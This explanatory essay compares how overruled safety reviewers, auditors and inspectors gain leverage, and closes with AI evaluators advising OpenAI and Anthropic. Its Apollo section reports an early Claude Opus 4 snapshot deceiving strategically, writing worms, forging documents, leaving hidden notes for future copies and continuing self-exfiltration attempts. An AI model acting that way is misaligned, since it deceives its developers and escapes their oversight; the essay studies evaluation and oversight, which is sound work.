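In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval, and can withdraw a drug more quickly if the trial fails. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to complete its confirmatory trial of aducanumab, so the drug was an obvious example for supporters of the change. Doctors had already complained for years about slow confirmatory trials, especially for cancer drugs.

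Biogen gave up aducanumab in January 2024. It said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. The drug had sold very little without broad Medicare coverage, so the committee's view prevailed in practice through Medicare, which the committee did not advise.

By resigning, the three members gave up the chance to question the evidence for later drugs from inside the committee. In June 2023 the same committee considered lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, and its six voting members unanimously found that a large trial had confirmed a benefit. The evidence was stronger this time, and the three might have agreed.

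### NASA's safety panel resigns after Columbia

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its outside experts advised NASA, which could ignore them. By early 2002 the panel was warning that NASA's budget would not maintain the space shuttle's level of safety, because the agency kept putting off improvements to the vehicles and repairs to ageing ground equipment. That April, Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair, told a congressional hearing that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. He was worried mainly about later flights, because he expected the safety margin to shrink unnoticed.

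On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. The panel had warned about money and neglected upgrades but had not predicted this accident. A larger budget might have bought better equipment without fixing the foam problem. The panel was more accurate about the organisation, because the accident investigators also blamed schedule pressure and a weak safety system.

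All nine panel members resigned that September, after the investigators and members of Congress criticised the panel as ineffective. The nine said they wanted to let NASA start afresh. NASA appointed new members within a few months, and in 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA.

These resignations came too late to influence the decisions the panel had warned about. They did make it easier to redesign the panel, but seven deaths had already given Congress and NASA ample reason to do so. If the members had resigned together in April 2002, they might have drawn more attention to the budget. But NASA would also have lost the people who were pressing for the upgrades, and there is no way to know whether Congress would have paid for them.

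### The engineers who left Mount Polley

Knight Piésold, an engineering firm, designed the tailings dam at Mount Polley, a copper and gold mine in British Columbia. It also served as engineer of record, the firm formally responsible for the design. It was closer to the work than an independent reviewer, but the mine depended on its professional judgement in a similar way. In early 2011, Knight Piésold handed the role of engineer of record to another firm, AMEC.

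In its parting letter, dated that February, it warned that the dam walls and the pond behind them were getting large, and stressed that the mine needed to monitor, build and operate them properly to prevent future problems. The public learned of the letter only after the dam gave way on 4 August 2014. The collapse killed nobody but released about 25 million cubic metres of water and waste into nearby lakes and streams.

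The letter reads more as sensible advice to the owner of almost any growing dam than as a prediction. An independent panel of engineers concluded in January 2015 that the dam had failed because of a weak layer of clay and silt in the ground beneath it. The original site investigations had not recognised the danger, and the designers had not allowed for it. Knight Piésold had missed the weakness itself, so it could not have warned the mine about it. The panel also found that the dam's steep outer slope contributed to the failure, and a gentler slope would have helped even if nobody knew about the clay.

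The letter does not show that the mine had overruled the firm, or that the firm left in protest. Engineering firms leave projects for many ordinary reasons, including fees and workload. Someone living downstream in 2011 could have learned very little from the departure alone. She would have needed to know whether Knight Piésold had made recommendations that the mine had not carried out, and whether AMEC knew about them. A duty to answer those questions in writing would have made the departure more useful, although it would not have revealed the clay.

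### Rules that make auditors explain their exits

Financial regulators have tried to solve this problem by making silent exits harder. In the United States, a listed company must file a notice with the SEC within four business days when its auditor resigns or the company dismisses it. The notice goes under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular accounts. The company must say:

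- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed;
- whether the auditor's reports for the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion;
- whether the two had disagreed over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in a way that would have affected the auditor's report if they had not settled it;
- whether the auditor had raised certain other concerns, such as doubts about whether it could rely on what managers told it.

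The company must also show the notice to the departing auditor, ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it, and file that letter publicly. This makes it risky for managers to describe a bitter dispute as a routine change. However, the rule does not require anyone to give the reason for the departure, so an auditor who leaves because she distrusts a client can sometimes say only that there were no disagreements.

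British law requires an auditor who leaves a listed company to give the company a written statement of the reasons for leaving. If the statement contains something that shareholders or creditors ought to know, the company has 14 days to send it to shareholders or ask a court for permission not to. Copies also go to the public companies register and the audit regulator. An auditor who resigns can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear the explanation.

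These duties give the auditor less choice about whether to speak. Unlike the engineer, who made an empty threat to tell the insurer, an auditor who must file a statement doesn't need to threaten, and the client knows in advance that a departure will attract attention.

Investors learn more from an auditor's departure when they know whether it involved a disagreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listed companies have a serious hidden problem in their accounts, and in one year auditors leave 15 of those 50 and 38 of the 950 sound companies. An investor who knows only that an auditor has left should raise the estimated chance of a hidden problem from 5% to 28% (15 in 53). Now suppose the departure notices disclose a disagreement at ten of the troubled companies and two of the sound ones. The chance is then 83% (10 in 12) if the notice discloses a disagreement and about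 12% (5 in 41) if it doesn't. Disclosure therefore also protects the 36 sound companies whose auditors left for ordinary reasons from some unwarranted suspicion.

Share prices suggest that real investors do learn something from these departures. Susan Shu's *Auditor resignations* (2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients that had become riskier to audit because of possible lawsuits, and that the market tended to react badly to resignations. Investors may not have been reacting to the auditor's judgement alone, because troubled companies often release other bad news around the same time, and a company that loses its auditor may have to pay more for the next one. But managers who own shares lose money when the price falls, whatever the cause, which gives them a reason to settle a dispute before the auditor leaves.

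## How can a reviewer keep access and get others to act?

The disclosure rules for auditors apply when an auditor is leaving. She can tell investors what she and the company disagreed about, but she won't see next year's accounts. To influence the next decision, a reviewer has to stay in place, and someone with more power than the manager has to hear about the refusal in time to act. Some laws and contracts try to arrange both before any dispute begins.

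### Making the Energy Secretary refuse twice

The US Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons, stores the waste from making them, and regulates the safety of its own work. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five outside experts with a technical staff, to advise the department on safety. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Board oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites and has inspectors at five of those sites. The Board can't fine the department or set its rules.

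Instead, the Board relies on a procedure laid down in U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section that follows it:

1. The Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation at least 30 days before the final one, so that the Secretary can comment.
2. It publishes the final recommendation and invites comments from the public.
3. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
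4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. The Secretary has 90 days to write a plan for whatever he or she accepts and normally a year to complete it. If the work will take longer, Congress must receive an explanation.

When the Board believes a danger is imminent or severe, it also sends the recommendation to the President, who decides whether to accept it.

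The Energy Secretary has to refuse a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board twice, while an agency that turns down the NTSB has to explain itself only once. The second round gives the department a chance to change its mind, as it did over a 2020 recommendation about its nuclear safety rules. The department at first accepted only part of the recommendation. The Board revised and reaffirmed it in June 2021, and the Secretary accepted it that September, according to the Federal Register. But the Board had changed some of its requests, and a new administration had taken office since the original recommendation, so the second round may not fully explain the change.

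The Board also has to watch what happens after the department accepts a recommendation. In February 2019 it recommended better safeguards for work on nuclear explosives at Pantex, the Texas plant where the department assembles and dismantles warheads. The department wrote its plan without talking to the Board's staff, and the Board concluded that the plan would not solve the problem. It repeated the recommendation and held a public meeting that December, where the department agreed to write a new plan. This time the two staffs worked together, and the Board was satisfied with the result. Without staff who could judge the first plan, the Board might have counted the recommendation as a success.

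### Order 140.1

The 1988 law promised the Board "ready access" to whatever it considered necessary. A departmental manual, first developed with the Board in 1996, explained how officials should cooperate. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, having shown the Board a draft only 18 days earlier. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order conflicted with the law or with long-standing practice in several ways:

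- The department would decide what access the Board needed, although the law left that judgement to the Board.
- Officials could withhold drafts and keep the Board's staff out of meetings about decisions the department had not yet made.
- The order exempted facilities where an accident would have only local consequences.
- It defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside the site boundary, which excluded the workers.

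Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33* reported that the Board's technical director said the order could cut the number of facilities open to the Board by about 70%. At Pantex, the Board's staff had attended experts' deliberations on the safety of nuclear explosives for about 25 years before officials began shutting the staff out in 2018.

The department argued that the manual was out of date and had blurred the difference between a regulator and its adviser. This argument had some merit, because the manual had let the Board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power Congress never gave it. The directors of the national laboratories had also complained that the Board was becoming, in effect, the regulator of work unrelated to weapons. According to Exchange Monitor, Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette said the department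 had never sought to deny the Board access to a facility or to the materials it needed.

The Board held two public hearings in 2018 with senior department officials, and in April 2019 its chairman told Congress that all the members thought the order broke the law. In December 2019 Congress changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and applied it to every facility, whatever its hazard category. The new law also confirmed that the Board's work covered employees and contractors and that its staff could see material from unfinished decisions. If the Secretary denied a written request, both agencies had to report the denial to Congress, and the Secretary had to give the reason.

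The department issued a new order in June 2020 without the provisions GAO had criticised, but by then the restrictions had lasted two years. The cause of the change is clearer than in most cases of overruling, because the department had defended its order against the Board for well over a year and then rewrote it to match the new law.

Order 140.1 took longer to take effect at some sites. A contractor's representative at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, told GAO in January 2020 that his company was not yet working under the order because its contract still required it to follow the old manual. The department could change its own instructions quickly, but the company's duties would not change until the contract was amended.

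### A stronger right and a weaker Board

The 2019 law also barred Board members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended. The President appoints members and the Senate confirms them, so the Board shrinks if they don't act. It lost its quorum of three in January 2025. In October a second member's term ended, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). GAO had warned that a Board of one could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. The departing member delegated some powers to senior staff, including authority to demand reports from the department.

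Summers (2025) told Congress that the department had denied none of the Board's written requests in the first half of 2025. DNFSB (2026) again reported no formal denials for the second half of the year but complained of late replies. In April, Lee (2026) asked the department either to say how it would grant the outstanding requests or to deny them formally. The department had supplied one of the five items on the Board's January list over the previous four months.

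By July the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, according to Lee (2026). Some of the denials ended access that the Board's staff had had for years. They stopped the Board from evaluating electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports. The Board called these denials the most significant in its history, according to a press report reposted by the campaign group SRS Watch. It also said the department was not honouring a 2022 memorandum meant to settle what the Board could see (Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026)). In November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (2026) described similar gaps at the Nevada site. The Board had told Congress in a letter that schedules of highly hazardous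 work and operational databases were among the things it could not see.

These are mostly the Board's accounts, and some of the denials may have been justified. But the law gave the Board a stronger right of access in 2026 than in 2018. The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. GAO pointed out in 2020 that the two agencies read the second exception differently. The Board thought it applied to individuals, while some of the department's lawyers suggested it applied more broadly. No neutral party had the job of settling the question quickly.

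The Board could still tell Congress about the denials, and it did. In 2018 it had also been able to hold hearings, where senior officials had to defend the order in public, but it lost that ability when it lost its quorum. The reporting rule covered denials but not unanswered requests, so a department that didn't reply didn't have to give Congress a reason.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, and an engineer had warned that the building was unsafe. Managers ordered the workers back inside anyway. Auditors hired by Western clothing brands had visited factories in the building, but had mostly looked at working conditions and had not assessed the structure.

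The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. The contract bound the brands that bought from the factories, but not the factories, which did not sign. It worked roughly as follows.

Engineers employed by the Accord inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The factory owner and the brands that bought from the factory then agreed a repair plan with deadlines, and the Accord published the inspection report and the plan. The brands had to make sure the owner could afford the work, for example by lending money or paying more for clothes. If an owner refused to make the repairs, the Accord sent a series of warnings. After the last one, every brand in the Accord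 had to stop buying from that owner.

This gave the engineers much more leverage than an ordinary adviser has. In the bargaining model, publication made q almost 1, and D was the loss of all the owner's customers in the Accord at once. A brand that dropped a dangerous factory on its own might only have handed a cheap supplier to its competitors, but under the Accord the competitors had to leave too.

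By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards found in the original inspections, according to the Accord's own figures. The share reached about 93% by 2021. Each hazard counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a missing exit sign or a weak column. Only about one factory in ten had finished every original repair by 2018, and many had missed their deadlines. Slow and expensive jobs, such as installing fire alarms and strengthening buildings, made up much of the remaining work.

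The inspections also missed hazards outside the Accord's remit. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had inspected the factory, but the Accord's programme did not include boilers at the time. It began to add them after the explosion.

It is harder to say how much of the repair work the Accord caused, because owners had just seen what a collapse could do and buyers everywhere were nervous. A rough comparison is the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme of Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies. It did not give unions an equal share in running it or the right to take brands to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. This suggests that arbitration was not essential to getting factories repaired, though it doesn't show that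 the Alliance did better than the Accord, since many factories supplied both groups and the two programmes counted repairs differently. Like the Accord, the Alliance cut off factories that refused to make repairs, and this threat may have been the main reason factories complied in both programmes. Factories outside both programmes, which the government was supposed to supervise, made much slower progress.

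### When the unions took brands to arbitration

The arbitration clause mattered most when a brand failed to meet its obligations. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives heard complaints first, and either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award, so a brand could not end the matter by ignoring the award.

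In 2016 two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped them pay for the work. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the claims could go ahead. Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

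No tribunal decided whether the brands had broken the agreement, and the public never learned their names. But the threat of an enforceable decision probably brought about the settlements, since they came soon after the ruling that let the cases proceed, and a company that had apparently been unwilling to pay for repairs then paid for them. The threat took about a year and a half to work, which is a long time for people working in a building with no fire alarm.

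In Bangladesh, factory owners objected to foreign brands and unions controlling inspections in their country. A factory that the Accord had cut off went to court, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. After several extensions and a deal with the manufacturers' association, a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Manufacturers, brands and unions have equal numbers of seats on its board, so factory owners now help run the body that inspects them. Local control may make the system last longer, but it could also make it harder to cut off a well-connected owner.

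Brands and unions kept the arbitration clause in the successor agreements of 2021 and 2023, and extended the programme to Pakistan. A brand could therefore still face a claim after the Accord stopped employing the inspectors in Bangladesh.

### Peach Bottom

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, visit each nuclear plant and report privately to the company's chief executive. INPO has no legal power to shut a reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the system *Hostages of Each Other*, because companies knew that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

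INPO repeatedly criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, partly because operators had lax standards and managers tolerated them. The company promised improvements, but the problems continued. INPO kept its evaluations confidential, so people living near the plant could not press the company to act on them.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after its investigators confirmed a tip that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. While the plant was closed, the company spent millions of dollars a month on replacement electricity.

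While the reactors were still idle, INPO bypassed the managers and appealed to the company's board. In early 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, blamed the plant's condition on the company's top management and argued that the company's recovery plan did not address the cause. The company's president and chairman left within months. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million that August, then the agency's largest fine, and allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989.

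INPO identified the management problem years before the shutdown, but its private criticism did not solve it. The NRC closed the plant after a tip about sleeping operators, and presumably would have done so without INPO. INPO's strongest claim to influence is that it helped force out the company's top executives. After the industry's own experts had blamed those executives, the board would have struggled to blame only a few operators. But the directors might have replaced the executives anyway, because the shutdown was costing the company so much and the NRC wanted changes above plant level before it would allow a restart.

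The appeal to the board worked when it did because the company already faced a heavy loss. In 1985, the same letter would have reached directors whose plant was running and earning money. If INPO had told the NRC then how little its private criticism was achieving, the regulator might have acted sooner, but companies might also have become less frank with INPO's visiting teams. The industry has since given INPO's ratings more financial weight through the companies' jointly owned insurer, which considers them when setting premiums.

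### Two business days to reach the regulator

INPO could choose when to appeal to a board, whereas Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act requires financial auditors to do so. Congress added the section in 1995 to stop auditors from keeping quiet about fraud they found.

An auditor who comes across signs that a listed company has broken the law must work out whether it probably did and how that would affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, she must tell management and make sure the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knows. If the company deals with the problem, the process can end there.

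She must send a formal report to the full board if she reaches all of the following conclusions:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts.
- Senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made them.
- Their failure will probably oblige her to depart from a standard audit opinion or resign.

The deadlines are then short. Suppose she reports to the board on a Monday. The board must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give her a copy of the notice. If she hasn't received it by then, she must send her own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. She can also resign, but she must still send the report.

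Section 10A also protects the auditor from being sued by investors over the conclusions in her report, and the SEC can fine her if she fails to send one. A professional rule that penalised silence in this way would have made the engineer in the bargaining model more believable.

Auditors have rarely used it. GAO found in 2003 that the SEC had received 29 reports since the rules took effect in 1996, or about four a year from a market with many thousands of listed companies. In another study of roughly the same period, GAO counted 919 announcements by companies correcting their accounts because of irregularities. Many of those cases involved mistakes or aggressive accounting and no illegal act, so not all of them called for a report. But the difference is large enough to suggest that auditors missed some illegal acts or found reasons not to report them.

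The low number could also mean that the law works. A board that knows its auditor must go to the SEC within days has a strong reason to fix the problem first, in which case there is no report. The count therefore can't distinguish problems that boards fixed from problems that auditors kept quiet about. Auditors also have plenty of room to avoid reporting to the SEC, since they judge for themselves whether managers have responded in a "timely and appropriate" way. An auditor who resigns before she has investigated fully may never reach the conclusions that would require her to report, although her client must still announce her departure on Form 8-K. The 2003 count is also old, and it ended less than a year after Congress tightened the rules for auditors and audit committees in response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

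### Contract terms that survive a dispute

No law like Section 10A protects the engineer at the packaging plant. Like an evaluator that tests AI models under a private agreement, she has to get her protection from her contract, and she has the best chance of getting it before anyone finds a crack. The terms below would help, though their details are illustrative.

| Term | What the contract could say | What it guards against |
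|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | The engineer works for two years, and stays until a successor has started | A gap with no reviewer |
| Limited grounds for termination | The plant may dismiss her for missed work, dishonesty or leaking secrets, and for nothing else | Dismissal over a finding |
| Continued access | She can see the press, its records and its operators throughout a dispute; a request unanswered after five working days counts as refused | Exclusion, or delay that never becomes a refusal |
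| Named recipients | If the manager rejects a finding, she sends it to a named director and to the insurer within two days | A manager who keeps the disagreement to himself |
| Arbitration | An independent arbitrator rules within three weeks on whether each side has kept to the contract | A right that nobody enforces |

A guarantee against dismissal does little if the manager can reassign the engineer to unrelated work, so the contract also has to protect the scope of her job. A named recipient needs both the power to act and a reason to use it. Members of Congress received the Safety Board's denial reports in 2026, but they had many other matters to handle. The plant's insurer would have to pay for an accident, so it has a better reason to read the engineer's letter.

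Arbitrators can readily tell whether the plant locked the engineer out or dismissed her for a reason the contract doesn't allow, but they may be no better than the manager at judging whether a cracked press will last until spring. The Accord avoided much of this difficulty by having its own engineers decide what was unsafe, which left a tribunal to decide only whether the brands had done what they promised. If the danger is urgent, the contract also needs an interim rule, such as running the press at half load until the arbitrator decides.

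These protections can make the engineer's threats believable. In the earlier example, telling the insurer would cost her $12,000 in future fees, and she valued the gains at only $8,000, so the manager could safely ignore her threat. If a fixed-term contract guarantees $6,000 of those fees whatever she reports, telling the insurer puts only the other $6,000 at risk, which is less than the $8,000 she gains. The manager then has to take her threat seriously, and he stops the press because the chance of discovery has risen from 0.2 to 0.4.

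The drawback of a fixed term is that the plant can't easily get rid of an engineer who turns out to be careless or needlessly strict. It also protects a lenient reviewer from a board that wants a tougher one. In Gujarat, the new rules kept plants from dismissing their auditors but also sent other engineers to repeat some of the readings, so auditors could have job security without everyone having to trust their work.

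The protection also weakens as the contract runs out. Once only $2,000 of guaranteed fees remains, telling the insurer puts $10,000 at risk, and her threat is again not credible. She might therefore be more accommodating in her second year than in her first. A longer contract would postpone the problem. If the contract barred renewal, she would have no future fees from the plant to protect, though she might still want a reference. The insurer or the board could also choose her successor, so that the manager could not wait for her term to end and then hire someone more lenient.

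## What happened when AI developers did not follow evaluators' advice?

Most evaluators of AI models have worked without the contract terms that would protect the engineer, and many have needed the developer's permission to publish.

In 2016, DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI company DeepMind, appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers who could publish reports without its approval. In June 2018, the reviewers asked how well DeepMind Health could resist if its parent company told it to break its promises. That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google. The panel, which had no say in how long it would last, came to an end. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one.

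METR began with much less freedom. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2023. OpenAI gave the team several early versions but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what else it can do. METR later said that nobody should regard this work, or its similar work on Anthropic's Claude, as an audit or as meaningful oversight. There was no formal agreement that its findings would inform the decision to release. It had also worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, so the public would not have known if a developer had overruled it.

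### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. OpenAI therefore could not withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tried to find out before release what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

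METR reviewed the method using an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, transcripts from a trial run on another model, and answers from the researchers. OpenAI counted a recommendation as in scope only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned either extra tests or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities, and was feasible within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it about attackers with more money and expertise than the company had assumed.

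METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI then ran its experiments, told METR which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI gave this reply voluntarily, whereas the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the NTSB a similar one. METR's count of the results is below.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
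|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Reducing the danger | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI reported adopting nine recommendations. The difference from METR's count may come from the sixth urgent request, which METR considered only partly addressed. METR was fairly generous elsewhere. It had asked for graphs showing how the model's biology and hacking results improved with more computing time, and it counted this request as implemented although OpenAI supplied graphs for only one evaluation.

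Some of the advice clearly improved the tests. METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the experts' scores, so a model's result there could decide whether OpenAI rated it High. After METR asked for further checks, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because the old one had overstated their performance. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes to the training data so that the fine-tuned model could practise spotting errors.

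It is less clear whether METR affected the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, and OpenAI published the weights. The group might have reached the same conclusion with the original tests, but METR's advice strengthened the evidence for it. The advice could also have changed the decision if the improved tests had shown a more dangerous model.

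### The request for a clear threshold

OpenAI did not fully meet the urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model as High. Suppose a model beats the experts on three of four tests. If the company has already said that a High rating requires beating them on all four, outsiders can check its decision. Otherwise, the company can decide how much the fourth test matters after seeing the score.

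OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process" that weighed test results, likely threats and available safeguards. It did explain why it had included ProtocolQA, which was part of what METR had asked for. There is also a reasonable case for using judgement, since under a rigid rule OpenAI would have relied on ProtocolQA even while the test overstated what models could do.

METR raised the matter again when it saw the published paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. But it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had set them, so METR couldn't check whether they were strict or whether OpenAI had kept to them. As a compromise, METR suggested that OpenAI could update its thresholds as new tests appeared, provided it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

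OpenAI accepted most of the urgent advice about how to run its experiments, which was designed to take less than three weeks to carry out. Publishing a threshold would have restricted it more in the long run, because outsiders could have held the company to that threshold when it wanted to release later, more capable models. OpenAI may have had other reasons for refusing, such as not wanting to show attackers which abilities it considered dangerous. When METR persisted, OpenAI gave it a new answer but not the information it wanted.

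METR could still tell the public that the request was unresolved, though its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the text. OpenAI approved a post that criticised the company, and METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions. METR did make one material cut. Its discussion of the threshold request had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft, but OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the company considered its drafts confidential.

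Comparing the two versions would have helped readers judge how OpenAI had responded to the advice. But a company can have good reasons to keep drafts private, since people write more freely when nobody will quote their first attempt. METR disclosed that it had removed the reference, so readers know that the drafts differed in some relevant way, but not how.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

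In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document about the model's safety. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model, taken partway through its development. Apollo was looking for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions.

Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In the test scenarios, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Even so, it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either internally or publicly.

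Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that an outside group had recommended against releasing "that version" of Opus 4. Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, so it would be imprecise to say that Anthropic released Opus 4 against an evaluator's advice.

According to Anthropic, the snapshot had a severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave in a particular product. Early versions, for example, helped sell sham medical products in almost every trial. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other training changes, after which the model very rarely followed such instructions.

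Anthropic believed the model's obedience to instructions explained most of Apollo's results, though not all of them. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used the kind of prompt that asks for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to infer how the model would behave in real use. But it agreed that the increase over its previous model was a serious concern.

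Apollo advised against deploying a particular snapshot, and Anthropic publicly released a different version after working on what it thought was the main cause of the problem, so Apollo was not overruled on the public release. It is less clear whether Apollo was overruled on internal use. Apollo had warned against that too, and Anthropic did not say in its reply whether its staff kept using the snapshot after receiving the advice.

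Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from its own tests, which used similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. The fix may have worked, and Anthropic's tests may have been sound, but Apollo, which had found the problem, had not checked the fix.

Quartz reports that the US and UK governments' AI institutes also tested the model before release, focusing on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. Those subjects overlap with scheming, but a favourable result on them would not show that the deception Apollo found was gone. In a discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor called the decision not to hire Apollo again for the final tests "a strange choice", but thought other companies were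 far worse because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions.

Anthropic's own findings give some support to the case for a retest. In its tests, a model that believed it had already begun copying itself off the company's servers generally continued. Anthropic began to correct this only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. The company was not very worried, because it trusted its security against a model of this ability and found that its models generally avoided starting such attempts. After seeing new results, Apollo might have accepted that reasoning or repeated its advice.

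Apollo cannot take full credit for the repairs either. Anthropic said it had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, so it would probably have worked on the problem anyway. Apollo provided independent confirmation, and perhaps a stronger reason to finish the repairs before release.

Anthropic deserves credit for printing Apollo's adverse advice in its own system card, since it could have summarised the findings more gently. But readers learned of the advice when the model was already on sale. In the bargaining model, q was close to 1 by then, yet publicity could no longer delay the release and could only affect how Anthropic handled the next model.

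### METR accepts a conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic also began asking METR to review its written arguments about risk. It published METR's comments alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a trial run from summer 2025. The Anthropic team said it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and had decided to publish before settling the remaining disagreements. This was close to rejecting advice openly, which lets reviewers check a developer's reasons as an engineer can check a manager's, although the reviewers had little time to persuade the team.

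A review published in May 2026 produced a sharper disagreement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D). A model that can do R&D by itself could greatly speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not readily replace even its entry-level researchers.

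The model already scored near the top on most of the tests Anthropic used for this purpose, so they could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with this evidence:

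- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it impossible.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with those who had given the reassuring answer.
- The survey described one of its purposes as "ruling out" a higher risk level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.
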